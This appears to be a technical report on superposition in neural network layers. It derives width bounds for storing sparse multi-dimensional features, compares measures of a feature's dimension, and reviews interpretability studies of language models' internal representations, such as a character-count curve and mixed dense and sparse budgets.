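The coordinate count did not determine where the necessary width falls between order k² and order (kr)², ignoring logarithms. Extending the argument that Borobia and colleagues use for single directions determines this for any linear readout, including one that does not use Vᵢ itself.

The responses of all readouts to all features form an Nr-by-Nr matrix. Its rank is at most d, and accurate readout of each feature on its own requires a trace of at least Nr(1 − ε). Its squared entries therefore sum to at least the squared trace divided by d. Each row corresponds to the readout of one coordinate of one feature, and in at least one row the squared entries sum to at least Nr(1 − ε)²/d.

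Now cut this row into N pieces of r entries, one piece per feature. When k other features are active, each value vector can point along its own piece of the row, and the error is then the sum of the lengths of the k pieces. Any k of these pieces must therefore have lengths that sum to at most ε. All but k of them can then have a length of at most ε/k, so the squared entries of the row sum to little more than Nε²/k² when N is much larger than k². Comparing the two sums shows that the width must be at least about

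rk²(1 − ε)²/ε².

For a million features with 20 active and a tolerance of one half, the exact calculation gives a minimum of 398 layer dimensions per feature dimension. Six-dimensional features therefore need a layer with at least 2,390 dimensions. For 11-dimensional features (r = 11), the minimum is about 4,380, so no arrangement of subspaces in a layer of width 4096 lets a linear readout meet the guarantee.

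Garg and colleagues' limit for one-dimensional features still applies. Together, the two limits require a width of order k²(r + log(N/k)/log k), while a width of order k²(r + log N) suffices. The required and sufficient widths differ by a factor of about log k on the second term. The new limit assumes that any k features can be active together and that their value vectors can point in any direction. A circle centred on zero meets the second condition because its points lie in every direction of the plane.

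### Decoders that look for active subspaces

In compressed sensing, a signal is block-sparse if its non-zero entries come in known groups. Decoders for these signals search for active groups instead of single active coordinates.

One such decoder is a block version of orthogonal matching pursuit. At each step it projects the unexplained part of x onto every subspace and selects the subspace with the longest projection. It then refits the values of all selected features by least squares and repeats with what is left. Another decoder solves a single optimisation problem. It finds the value vectors that reproduce x with the smallest sum of lengths. For r = 1 this is basis pursuit.

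Eldar and colleagues prove that both decoders recover all active features if the subspaces are sufficiently different. They measure this by block coherence, which is the overlap δ divided by r when each Vᵢ has orthonormal columns. This assumption costs nothing, as Eldar and Bölcskei (2008), in *Block-Sparsity*, explain. One can replace any basis of a subspace with an orthonormal one by changing the coordinates of the value vector, and the same features remain active. In terms of the overlap, their recovery condition is

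k < (1/δ + 1)/2.

The dimension r does not appear in this condition because the overlap already accounts for every direction in each subspace. If the decoder does not use the groups, the condition becomes kr < (1/μ + 1)/2, where μ is the largest inner product between any two basis vectors.

Eldar and colleagues construct a case in which the difference is as large as possible. At a width of 4096 with r = 4, their construction gives two sets of 1,024 subspaces, which are orthogonal within each set and overlap by 1/32 between sets. The block condition guarantees recovery of 16 active features. With the least favourable choice of basis, the condition for separate coordinates guarantees recovery of only 16 active coordinates, or four features.

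Knowing the groups improves the guarantee only for some arrangements. For a dictionary of arbitrary directions, Eldar and colleagues can prove an improvement only if r exceeds roughly √d, which is 64 at this width. They also warn that dividing random Gaussian directions into groups generally gives unsatisfactory guarantees. But in their simulations with such a dictionary (400 random directions in 40 dimensions, in groups of four), the block decoder recovered signals far more often than the ordinary one. The guarantee is therefore a conservative estimate of how well these decoders work.

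Like the linear guarantee, the coherence condition requires an overlap of order 1/k and hence a width that grows with k². Results based on the restricted isometry property avoid the square. *Model-Based Compressive Sensing* (2008) gives a sufficient width of order

kr + k log(N/k)

for k active groups of size r, compared with kr log(N/k) if the decoder ignores the groups. For 20 active six-dimensional features out of a million, these expressions come to 336 and about 1,300 before constants.

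Candès and Recht (2011), in *Simple Bounds for Recovering Low-complexity Models*, provide constants. For random Gaussian directions, the decoder that minimises total length succeeds with high probability at a width of

(1 + β)k(√r + √(2 log N))² + kr,

where a larger β makes failure less likely. With β = 1/2, a million features and 20 active, the formula gives about 1,400 dimensions for r = 2 and 1,900 for r = 6. Their bound for separate coordinates, with its leading term also raised by half, gives 1,800 and 5,700. The probability of failure is below 2% in all four cases. The example layer's width of 4096 is therefore enough for six-dimensional features under the block formula but not under the coordinate formula.

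This guarantee is weaker than the one for linear readout in one respect. It holds for any single input chosen before the random directions, but one arrangement may not work for every input. Like basis pursuit, the decoder also has to solve an optimisation problem for each input.

### Why identity costs a logarithm and value costs r dimensions

The two terms in kr + k log(N/k) correspond to recovering the values of the active features and identifying which features are active. A decoder that is given the identities of the k active features still has to recover kr continuous values, which takes at least kr dimensions. If the active subspaces are linearly independent, kr dimensions are also enough for this task.

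Identifying which k of N features are active means choosing one set from a finite list. As in the counting argument for basis pursuit, each additional dimension makes a wrong choice less likely by a constant factor, so the number of dimensions needed scales with the logarithm of the number of sets, which is about k log(N/k). *Approximation Algorithms for Model-Based Compressive Sensing* (2014) gives the general rule: the required width is on the order of the number of active coordinates plus the logarithm of the number of permitted sets.

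Splitting a feature into r coordinates makes the decoder identify it r times. It treats the six coordinates of a feature as six separate choices from a list of six million, although identifying one of them identifies the other five. The linear formula, k²(log N + r), also adds log N and r instead of multiplying them. It has an extra factor of k because a fixed readout has to tolerate interference from all other active features without first identifying them.

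For 20 active features out of a million, log(N/k) is about 11. When a feature's dimension r is below 11, identifying the feature takes more width than storing its value, so going from one dimension to two raises the total width, ignoring constants, by only 8%. Storing the value takes more width once r exceeds 11, and when r is much larger than 11, doubling it nearly doubles the total.

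## Which dimension of a feature to count

The bounds for subspaces take the dimension r as given, but the dimension of a curved feature can be counted in several ways. One angle is enough to locate a day of the week on its circle, but the circle spans two dimensions. One coordinate is still enough to locate a point on a curve that spans twenty dimensions.

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish a feature's intrinsic dimension from its span dimension in a model they call an additive mixture of manifolds. Each feature takes its values on a manifold, such as a circle or sphere, and the activation vector is the sum of one point from each active feature's manifold. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the manifold. The span dimension is the dimension of the smallest subspace that contains the manifold. They define superposition as beginning when the span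 dimensions of all features sum to more than d. They offer the model because it allows rigorous analysis and do not claim that it describes real networks.

By this definition, the earlier example of 2,048 circles in orthogonal planes exactly fills its 4,096 dimensions, although the intrinsic dimensions sum to 2,048. If the features also vary in intensity, each circle becomes a disc, which raises its intrinsic dimension to two but leaves its span at two. Moving a circle's centre out of its plane raises the span to three. If the feature is sparse, a readout cannot cancel that offset by subtracting a constant, because the offset is present only when the feature is active.

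### Measures based on variance

The span counts a direction in full even if the curve barely extends along it. Two other measures account for variance, and both start from the covariance matrix of the feature's values on the inputs where it is active. The eigenvalues λᵢ of this matrix are the variances along the feature's principal axes.

The participation ratio is (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ². It equals r if r eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, and it is close to one if a single eigenvalue dominates. The other measure is the number of principal components needed to keep the error within a stated limit, for example to capture 95% of the variance.

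A closed curve with ten frequencies shows how much the measures can differ. At angle θ, its twenty coordinates are Rₙcos nθ and Rₙsin nθ for n from 1 to 10. If all angles are equally likely, each frequency contributes two equal eigenvalues. The table includes one version of the curve with the same variance at every frequency and another in which the variance halves with each successive frequency.

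| Measure | Circle | Equal variances | Halving variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Participation ratio | 2 | 20 | 6.0 |
| Components for 90% of variance | 2 | 18 | 7 |
| Components for 95% of variance | 2 | 19 | 9 |
| Components for 99% of variance | 2 | 20 | 14 |
| Span dimension | 2 | 20 | 20 |

The curve with halving variances has anywhere from 1 to 20 dimensions, depending on the definition. A 4096-dimensional space can hold 204 such curves at right angles to each other if each keeps its full span, and 455 if each keeps nine components. The span is also hard to measure. An eleventh frequency with a two-thousandth of the variance would raise the span to 22 and hardly change the participation ratio, but nobody could distinguish so small a component from noise in a real network.

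### What a linear readout needs

Exact linear readout requires as many dimensions as the feature's value vectors span, even when their intrinsic dimension is lower. A matrix that recovers the value vector at every point of a curve also recovers every weighted sum of those vectors, including sums that never occur as values, and these sums fill the span.

The guarantees from subspace packing therefore hold with r equal to the span dimension, but the lower limit of order rk² only partly carries over. Its proof assumes that each interfering feature's value vector can point in the least favourable direction, and a curve in twenty dimensions misses most directions. If all r eigenvalues are equal, a readout's average squared response to points on the curve is only 1/r of its largest squared response to vectors of the same length. With the average in place of the maximum, the same argument gives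 a lower limit of order k². A winding curve might therefore need less width than a feature whose values fill the whole subspace, although the argument provides no arrangement that achieves this.

If the readout may be slightly wrong, the layer can leave out the smallest components. Suppose every value vector has length one and the omitted components hold a share s of its squared length. The resulting error is at right angles to the interference on the remaining components, so the two squared errors add up. A tolerance of ε then leaves ε² − s for the squared interference. The first random-subspace bound becomes

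16k²(1 − s)(log N + r log 9)/(ε² − s),

where r is the number of components kept. The factor 1 − s appears because the shortened vectors also interfere less.

The next table shows this original calculation for a million curves with halving variances, with 20 active at a time and a tolerance of one half.

| Components kept | Share of variance omitted | Sufficient width |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 1,479,000 |
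| 14 | 0.7% | 1,165,000 |
| 10 | 3.0% | 1,011,000 |
| 8 | 6.2% | 1,001,000 |
| 6 | 12.4% | 1,203,000 |
| 4 | 24.9% | 148 million |

Keeping eight components gives the smallest width, about a third less than the full span requires. With only four, the omitted components use up almost the entire tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.1, it is best to keep all twenty. The right number depends on the accuracy that later layers need, so a fixed percentage of variance can't determine it. Keeping fewer components also saves width only if the layer omits the small ones. If the layer stores them and the readout ignores them, they still interfere with other features.

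### What a nonlinear decoder needs

A decoder that uses the exact shape of every curve can work with far fewer dimensions. Two different combinations of active features and angles are indistinguishable only if the difference between their activation vectors is zero. With k active curves of fixed intensity, each such difference depends on at most 2k angles. If the directions are random, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to keep every difference nonzero, by the same dimension count that underlies Whitney's embedding theorem. For 20 active curves, 41 dimensions are therefore enough, whether each curve spans two dimensions or twenty.

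That figure assumes unlimited precision. In a layer with 41 dimensions and a million curves, many different inputs would produce almost the same vector. Identifying the active features takes 338 bits, and specifying one of 150 positions on each active curve takes another 145. Each of the 41 coordinates would therefore have to carry about 12 bits. The span does not affect this calculation either, since the information depends on how many positions the decoder has to distinguish.

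This benefit does not extend to decoders that reconstruct the activation vector from a few fixed directions, even if they choose the directions nonlinearly. Bhalla and colleagues prove a recovery theorem for a manifold with span dimension r. It assumes that r of the dictionary's directions span the manifold's subspace and that no two directions overlap by 1/(2r − 1) or more. If the SAE's reconstruction error is also small, an idealised sparse decoder can represent the whole manifold accurately with one fixed group of at most r directions. The overlap must be below 0.33 for a circle and below 0.026 for a curve that spans twenty dimensions, though both have intrinsic dimension one.

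### How a language model stores a character count

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) examines a feature for which a trained network had to make this trade-off, the number of characters in the current line of text. When text has a fixed line width, a line breaks wherever the next word would not fit. To predict these breaks, a language model must track the character count, although its input consists of tokens rather than characters. The paper studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, represents this count.

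Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activation vectors after an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve with an intrinsic dimension of one. Six principal components capture 95% of their variance, so six is the number needed for a 5% error, and the full span could be much larger. Six components capture only 82% of the variance among the weight vectors of 150 classifiers trained by the same team to recognise the individual counts.

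The six dimensions affect the model's behaviour. Replacing the activation's position within them with the average for another count changed when the model broke the line. Removing the six dimensions substantially increased the model's errors only where the next token was a line break.

Gurnee and colleagues explain the number of dimensions as a compromise between capacity and resolution. Giving each of 150 counts its own dimension would waste capacity. Along a single direction, neighbouring counts must be far enough apart to be distinguished despite noise, so the vector for 150 would have to be very long. The model also rescales its activation vectors, which limits how well their lengths can distinguish counts. A curve in several dimensions can keep all the vectors about equally long and still separate neighbours.

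If 150 counts are evenly spaced and no vector is longer than one, neighbours are 0.007 apart on a single ray from zero, 0.042 apart on a circle, and 0.090 apart on a closed curve with three equally strong frequencies, which spans six dimensions. To get a separation of 0.090 on a ray, the longest vector would need a length of about 13.5.

The drawback is that distant counts are no longer at right angles. In the model, the similarity between two counts falls below zero as they move apart and then rises again, a pattern that Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. They reproduce it with a toy example in which points on a circle resemble only their near neighbours. In 150 dimensions, the points can have exactly these similarities. The best approximation in five dimensions keeps the five largest eigenvalues of the similarity matrix, which are its largest Fourier coefficients, and dropping the others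 produces the ringing. For the model's own curve, Fourier components explain at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components.

This supports the claim that the curve uses its dimensions well, but it does not predict that there should be six. A second count in the same model, the number of characters remaining, fits the explanation. Gurnee and colleagues studied this count up to 40, and two components capture 92% of the variance. A smaller range thus seems to need fewer dimensions, although two counts are too few to establish a rule.

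The extra dimensions improve resolution and also help the model compare the current count with the line width. Some of its attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, which gives a strong response shortly before the line is full. If the count were one-dimensional, a linear map could only rescale it, so the product of count and width would rise steadily without marking that point. A bound based on storage alone would not account for this use.

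A list of SAE latents also does not determine the dimension of the count feature. Gurnee and colleagues found ten latents for the count, with two or three active at a time. The feature's dimension could therefore be given as one, two or three, six, or ten, depending on the measure.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about dimensions taken from an idealised shape. It examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes four months after June. The model encodes each of the two numbers on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20. For whole numbers, the circle with period 2 reduces to a line, so each number takes seven dimensions. Training the model to bring these coordinates closer to perfect circles raised its accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3%.

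But when Todd and colleagues copied only the improved coordinates into the original model, accuracy rose to just 37.3%. They recovered most of the gain by copying the 16 directions that training had changed most. The circles therefore did not contain everything that training had improved. The rest may belong to the representation of the two numbers or to another part of the computation, so the experiment does not give a corrected dimension.

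### Manifold capacity

Neuroscientists have a theory of capacity for object recognition that already uses an effective dimension. A population of neurons responds differently to a dog seen from the front and from the side, and all its responses to the dog form one manifold. In *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017) ask how many such manifolds a linear classifier can separate. Each manifold gets a random label of plus or minus one, and a hyperplane through the origin must put all of the manifold's points on the correct side. The review *Neural population geometry* (2021) defines manifold capacity as the critical number of separable manifolds per neuron, which for a layer means per dimension.

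For single points, the answer follows from a count by Thomas Cover. Of the 2ᴺ ways to label N points in general position in d dimensions, a hyperplane through zero can produce

2 Σ C(N − 1, j), summed over j from 0 to d − 1,

where C(N − 1, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from N − 1. Dividing by 2ᴺ gives the probability that N − 1 fair coin flips produce at most d − 1 heads. This is exactly one half at N = 2d. For large d it is close to one below that point and close to zero above it, so the capacity is two points per dimension.

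If we replace each point with an unbounded D-dimensional flat, such as a line or plane, that does not pass through zero, the capacity falls.

1. The classifier computes the inner product of its weight vector with the input. If the weight vector had any component along a flat, this product would take both signs on it. The weight vector must therefore be orthogonal to all D directions of every flat.
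2. For N flats in general position, this imposes ND conditions and leaves d − ND dimensions for the weight vector.
3. In the remaining dimensions, each flat shrinks to a point. By Cover's result, the classifier can separate these points up to N = 2(d − ND).
4. Solving for N/d gives 2/(1 + 2D), or 1/(D + 1/2).

At a width of 4096, the capacity is 8,192 points, about 2,730 lines, 1,638 planes or 630 six-dimensional flats.

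Bounded manifolds fall between points and flats. Chung and colleagues show that the capacity for many of them depends mainly on a radius R and a dimension D, both derived from anchor points. A manifold's anchor point is a single point in its convex hull that can replace the whole manifold without changing the widest-margin hyperplane. It moves as the other manifolds change orientation. R is the anchor point's typical distance from the manifold's centre, divided by the centre's distance from zero, and D is the effective number of directions in which the anchor point moves.

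When R is small, capacity depends on the product R√D. At R√D = 1, capacity is about 0.52 manifolds per dimension, roughly a quarter of the capacity for points. A manifold with many dimensions can therefore use little capacity if it is small enough.

An ellipsoid's effective dimension, D, changes with its size. Chung and colleagues consider ellipsoids in 200 dimensions with ten long axes and 190 axes a tenth as long. For small ellipsoids, D is the participation ratio of the squared axis lengths, which is about 14. As they grow, D approaches 200, because the hyperplane has to avoid even the short axes. When the axis lengths come from an image-recognition network's responses to one class of images, D rises from about 15 to 1,023.

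For curves, even the participation ratio can be too high. Chung and colleagues analyse closed curves with equally strong frequencies, like the equal-variance curve above. When such a curve is small, its effective dimension is only about 2 log D, where D is now its span. For a span of 20, this gives about 6, while the participation ratio is 20. This is because the hyperplane only has to clear the point that sticks out furthest towards it, and a curve sticks out less than a ball of the same radius. When the curve is large, its effective dimension again approaches the span.

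The capacity of at most two manifolds per dimension applies to random labels split evenly between two classes, whereas picking out one feature gives nearly all manifolds the same label. Chung and colleagues show that such unbalanced labels can raise the capacity far above two for small manifolds, though it stays near 1/D for sufficiently large ones. Because of this difference in labels, these results cannot simply replace r in the superposition bounds, and the limit of two does not conflict with a layer that holds a million features.

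The theory also assumes that each input lies on a single manifold, but in superposition an activation vector is a sum of points from several manifolds. Treating every combination of active features as a separate manifold would require about 2³³⁸ manifolds for 20 active features out of a million. It would also violate the theory's assumption that the directions of different manifolds are uncorrelated, because many combinations share features and therefore directions.

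The classifier has to give the same answer everywhere on a manifold. It can detect that a text mentions a day of the week, but its output must not depend on which day. For the superposition bounds, the readout has to recover the day's position on the circle.

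## The case for a mixed budget of dense, sparse and correlated features

A layer of a language model probably holds several kinds of feature. Some are dense, meaning they are active on much of the input. Others are rare and need only one direction, and others are rare but need two or more dimensions. A single formula either overstates how much capacity the dense features use or ignores the extra dimensions that the third kind needs. A mixed budget has a separate term for each kind.

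### One width for all kinds of feature

With a separate term for each kind, the additive model becomes

x = c + Ug + Σ zᵢaᵢ + Σ Vⱼfⱼ + w.

The vector c is a constant offset. The D orthonormal columns of U span the reserved dimensions, and g holds the combined values of the dense features along those columns. The first sum covers sparse one-dimensional features, the second covers sparse multi-dimensional features, and w is the remainder.

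As before, the readout of a sparse feature subtracts the effect of c and ignores the reserved dimensions, and k active features with overlap δ cause an error of at most kδ if no value or value vector is longer than one. A remainder of length ρ adds at most ρ. The first random-subspace bound then gives a sufficient width of

D + 16k²(log N + r log 9)/(ε − ρ)²,

where N counts all sparse features and r is the largest dimension that any of them needs. Without the remainder, this is D plus a term of order k²(log N + r)/ε².

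This budget combines the earlier bounds and is original to this report. The lower limits combine in the same way. If dense values can be arbitrarily large, the width must be at least D plus a number of order k²(r + log(N/k)/log k). For the example layer, the lower limit with explicit constants is about 500 dimensions, while the best guarantee needs 88,500. The layer's width of 4096 lies between them, so the worst-case theory does not settle whether the layer is wide enough.

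### Exchange rates between kinds of feature

Each kind of feature uses width differently, so the budget does not give a fixed number of features per dimension. A dense feature takes one dimension. Adding a sparse feature takes almost none, because N, the number of sparse features, appears only inside a logarithm. But allowing one more sparse feature to be active at the same time can take more than a thousand dimensions.

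The table shows how many of a layer's 4096 dimensions are left for dense features after reserving enough to guarantee the readout of a million sparse ones. It assumes a tolerance of one half and no remainder, and uses the sharpest of the earlier guarantees for each r.

| Sparse features active at once | Lines (r = 1) | Planes (r = 2) | Six-dimensional subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,874 | 3,695 | 3,375 |
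| 2 | 3,211 | 2,495 | 1,213 |
| 3 | 2,106 | 495 | none |
| 4 | 559 | none | none |

Going from three active lines to four costs room for 1,547 dense features. Going from lines to planes with three active costs 1,611.

The number of sparse features lost for each added dense feature depends on how many dense features the layer already holds. With four active lines, the layer can hold exp((4096 − D)/256) sparse features, so each additional dense feature removes about 0.4% of them. That is 3,900 out of a million but only four out of a thousand. Once fewer than about 1,940 dimensions are left, the formula allows fewer sparse features than there are dimensions. It is then better to give every sparse feature its own axis, and each added dense feature replaces exactly one sparse feature.

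### Reading more features than dimensions when they correlate

So far, the budget treats interference as pure error. Correlated features can interfere in a way that helps the readout.

Shi and colleagues give the average squared error of a linear readout as the trace of (M − I)Σ(M − I)ᵀ, where M contains all inner products bᵢ·aⱼ and Σ is the covariance matrix of the feature values, which have mean zero. M has rank at most d, so with more than d features it cannot equal the identity. But the error is zero if M leaves unchanged every combination of feature values that occurs, which is possible whenever Σ has rank at most d.

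Three features in two dimensions are enough to show this. Let z₁ and z₂ be uncorrelated with variance one, and let z₃ = z₁ + z₂. The rows of the covariance matrix are (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2), and its rank is two because the third row is the sum of the others. The best M is the projection onto the plane in which the values vary:

| Readout | Weight on z₁ | Weight on z₂ | Weight on z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
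| Feature 1 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| Feature 2 | −1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Feature 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Two thirds of each feature's readout comes from the feature itself, and exactly one third comes from interference. For z₁ = 3 and z₂ = −1, for example, the first readout is 2 + 1/3 + 2/3 = 3, where the 2 comes from the first feature and the other two terms are interference. The directions are the earlier example's three vectors at 120 degrees to each other, with one reversed and all three shortened.

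The readout is exact only while the relation between the features holds. An input with z₁ = 1 and the others at zero breaks this relation and gives readouts of 2/3, −1/3 and 1/3. If z₃ also has an independent part with variance 0.3, the covariance has full rank, but the best linear readout in two dimensions loses only about 2% of the total variance.

In the mixed budget, D is therefore the number of independent directions in which the dense features vary, not the number of dense features. If the 100 dense features in the example layer varied in only 40 independent directions, 40 reserved dimensions would be enough.

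### Constructive interference in trained networks

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, call this effect constructive interference and argue that weight decay, a training penalty on the sum of squared weights, favours it. If a network relies on a ReLU to remove interference, each feature's direction needs a length of about one, so the squared lengths add up to about N, the number of features. With a projection like the one above, they add up to the width. In the example, the three directions have a total squared length of two instead of three. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the total is 1,000 instead of about 10,000.

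Prieto and colleagues tested this on realistic correlations by training small networks to compress and reconstruct lists of the words in a passage. Each list showed which of 10,000 common words appeared in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs of Wikipedia text. At a width of 200, words with related meanings formed clusters. At a width of 800, the clusters weakened, but they came back when training included weight decay.

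Interference from related words helped the network reconstruct "Beatles". The network could hardly reconstruct the word when it was the only one in the list. In real passages, it explained more than half of the word's variance, and the other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles". The network also used a negative bias and the ReLU to suppress false positives in passages with similar words but no "Beatles".

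In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout could recover at least half the variance of each of the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear readout. This split resembles the division between reserved and shared dimensions. However, 522 is less than 800, so the result does not show a trained network storing more linearly readable features than it has dimensions.

The arrangement also depends on the available width. In a synthetic test with 12 features whose correlations formed a cycle, networks with a ReLU placed the features on a circle when they had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions they switched to opposite pairs, and with twelve they gave each feature its own axis. Prieto and colleagues found a similar circle for the names of the months. A month circle of this kind consists of twelve correlated one-dimensional features, several of which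 can be active together. They distinguish it from circles that arise because a network stores the sine and cosine of an angle. In the mixed model, circles of correlated features belong in the sum over directions, and sine-and-cosine circles belong in the sum over subspaces.

### Groups of features that exclude one another

Negative dependence can save width too. An earlier construction gave each group of mutually exclusive features its own subspace, orthogonal to the others. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, found that training can produce this arrangement. They trained a small network to store 40 features, in two groups of 20, in 12 dimensions. On each input, each group had one active feature with probability 0.75 and otherwise none. The network placed the groups in two orthogonal five-dimensional subspaces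 and left only 5.9% of the variance unexplained.

Each feature in this experiment has a density of 3.75%, but each group has a density of 75%. If we treat a group as a single multi-dimensional feature, it is dense, and the mixed budget would reserve five dimensions for it.

Huang and Hahn also developed a method for finding such subspaces without knowing the features. It rotates the activation space, divides the coordinates into blocks and adjusts the rotation to bring each point as close as possible to its nearest neighbour within each block. Points in a correct block have close neighbours because they lie on a few lines, whereas they are more spread out in a block that mixes features from different groups. If two blocks still share much information, the method merges them.

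They tested the method on GPT-2 small, where earlier research had identified how the model carries out certain tasks. For each of five pieces of information, such as the identity of the previous token, they replaced the activation in one subspace at a time with its value from another input and measured how the effect was distributed across subspaces. On a scale where higher values mean fewer subspaces account for the effect, their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the best of five alternatives and 0.21 for a random rotation. This supports the claim that GPT-2 keeps some variables in separate subspaces, although it does not show that the features within each subspace exclude one another.

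Under the definition of Engels and colleagues, a group is reducible, like the dog breeds in the earlier example, and splits into its 20 members. This contradicts Huang and Hahn's suggestion that a group counts as one irreducible multi-dimensional feature under that definition.

### Groups from the spectrum of the directions

In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) look for groups of features using only the features' directions, not their activation statistics. They use the frame operator F = Σ aᵢaᵢᵀ, the same matrix that defines leverage. Its eigenspaces are orthogonal, so the parts of two features that lie in different eigenspaces do not interfere. They compute each feature's spectral measure, which is the share of its squared length in each eigenspace.

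Ivanov and colleagues give an example with five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along the remaining axis. The frame operator has eigenvalue 3/2 on the plane and 2 on the axis. A unit-length feature that lies within one eigenspace has a capacity of one over the eigenvalue, so rock, paper and scissors have capacity 2/3 each, and heads and tails have 1/2 each. The eigenspaces also show which features share dimensions, which the capacities alone do not. Ivanov and colleagues prove that in the standard toy model, when features use up all the available capacity, each lies in a single eigenspace.

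The eigenspace is a natural unit only if different groups have different eigenvalues. A second coin on a fourth axis would also have eigenvalue 2, so both coins would share one two-dimensional eigenspace of the frame operator. In a layer like the example, with a million random directions at width 4096, all eigenvalues would lie within about 13% of 244, so the spectrum would show no clear groups.

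### Effective features from entropy

A different approach avoids choosing a unit. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, train a sparse autoencoder and calculate each latent's share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs. The number of effective features is

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ),

the exponential of the entropy of these shares. If n latents have equal shares, F equals n, and unequal shares make it smaller. Dividing F by the layer's width gives their measure of superposition. In toy models with known features, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true amount.

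The next table applies the different units to the coin example. It assumes that every gesture is equally likely, each coin shows either side equally often, and all active values equal one.

| Unit | Hand game and one coin | Hand game and two coins |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | 5 | 7 |
| Mutually exclusive group | 2 | 3 |
| Eigenspace | 2 | 2 |
| Dimension | 3 | 4 |
| Effective feature | 4.9 | 6.9 |

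Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that can carry the features without interference. The example contradicts this if interference means a loss of information. With one coin, F is 4.9, but a linear readout with a constant term can recover all five on-off values exactly from three dimensions. The readout for rock multiplies the inner product with rock's direction by 2/3 and adds 1/3, which gives one for rock and zero for the other gestures. This works because exactly one gesture is always active, so the three gesture values sum to one and their covariance has rank two.

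Dense latents cause a larger problem. Suppose a set of sparse latents has F₀ effective features, and one dense latent then takes a share q of the total activation. The count becomes

F = F₀^(1−q) · exp(−q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q)).

With a million equally active sparse latents, the effect is as follows.

| Share of the dense latent | Effective features |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 921,000 |
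| 10% | 348,000 |
| 30% | 29,000 |
| 50% | 2,000 |
| 90% | 5.5 |

When the share is one half, the count falls below the width of 4096. This would indicate no superposition under Bereska and colleagues' measure, even though all one million sparse features are still present in the same directions.

If each feature in the example layer has one latent and active values of size one, the 100 dense features hold 60% of the activation, and F is about 7,800, or 1.9 per dimension. Without the dense features, F would be a million, or 244 per dimension. In general, F for a layer with both dense and sparse features is a weighted geometric mean of the two separate counts, multiplied by at most two. F therefore describes neither kind well, and calculating it for the sparse part alone and reporting D separately is more informative.

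### Fitted models with a dense and a sparse part

The simplest mixed model has D = 1. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, removed the direction of greatest variance from the activations of ten language models, trained an SAE on the rest and added the removed component back. At the middle layers, this direction held between 70 and 99.9% of the variance. It held 97% in GPT-2, so by the energy rule, reserving it there would reduce the average interference on other features by a factor of about 33.

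The separate direction improved the sparse part in every model tested, reducing the SAE's error outside that direction by 0.8% to 33.9%. Part of the gain came from an extra coefficient, because the new SAE had 64 active latents plus the removed component. When Delisle and Tan kept the total at 64 coefficients in four of the models, 68% to 99% of the gain remained.

The reserved direction need not belong to a dense feature. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token of each text reduced the direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, so most of that share came from a rare but enormous value. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stayed at 99.7% without the first tokens.

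In these experiments, standard SAEs with 64 active latents left 12 to 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained, which also gives an idea of the remainder's size. If the example layer's remainder had 12 to 33% as much energy as its sparse features, its typical length would be 1.5 to 2.6. That is far above the tolerance of one half, so the worst-case guarantee would fail. But the remainder's structure matters more than its size, because a remainder of this size pointing in random directions would typically change a readout by only 0.02 to 0.04.

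Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, divide activations by predictability instead. For each token, an attention mechanism constructs the predictable part from the preceding tokens, with no sparsity penalty. An SAE then represents the remainder, the novel part, with a few active latents. They trained this model on activations from Gemma 2 2B. The table gives the share of variance explained by each part alone and by both together. The last column is for a prediction module trained without the novel part.

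| Text | Predictable part | Novel part | Both parts | Prediction alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 11% | 64% | 73% | 29% |
| Web text | 17% | 66% | 79% | 40% |
| Code | 14% | 65% | 75% | 33% |

The predictable part accounts for 74 to 81% of the reconstruction's length but much less of the variance. A likely reason is that it includes most of the constant offset, which adds length but no variance. In the mixed model, the offset would belong in c and use no capacity.

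However, the division is not unique. On web text, the predictable part explains 17% of the variance in the joint model and 40% when trained alone. In a separate analysis, Lubana and colleagues projected activations onto those of the preceding 500 tokens and explained up to 80% of the variance. Their method also does not confine the predictable part to a fixed subspace, so these figures do not give a value for D.

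They also found that the intrinsic dimension of the activations increases steadily along a text. If this means that more features are active later in the text, the layer's budget should use the active count k from late positions, since an average over all positions would be too low.

### Whether the extra parts explain anything

A model with enough parts can fit any set of activations. If D equals the width, the dense part can reproduce every vector exactly without any sparse features. A large enough set of sparse directions can do the same, and the remainder accounts for anything the other parts miss.

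A good overall fit can hide problems in purely sparse models too. Delisle and Tan's standard SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. Across the ten models, the SAEs used between 38 and 106 latents to reconstruct that one direction, and these latents differed almost completely from one training run to the next.

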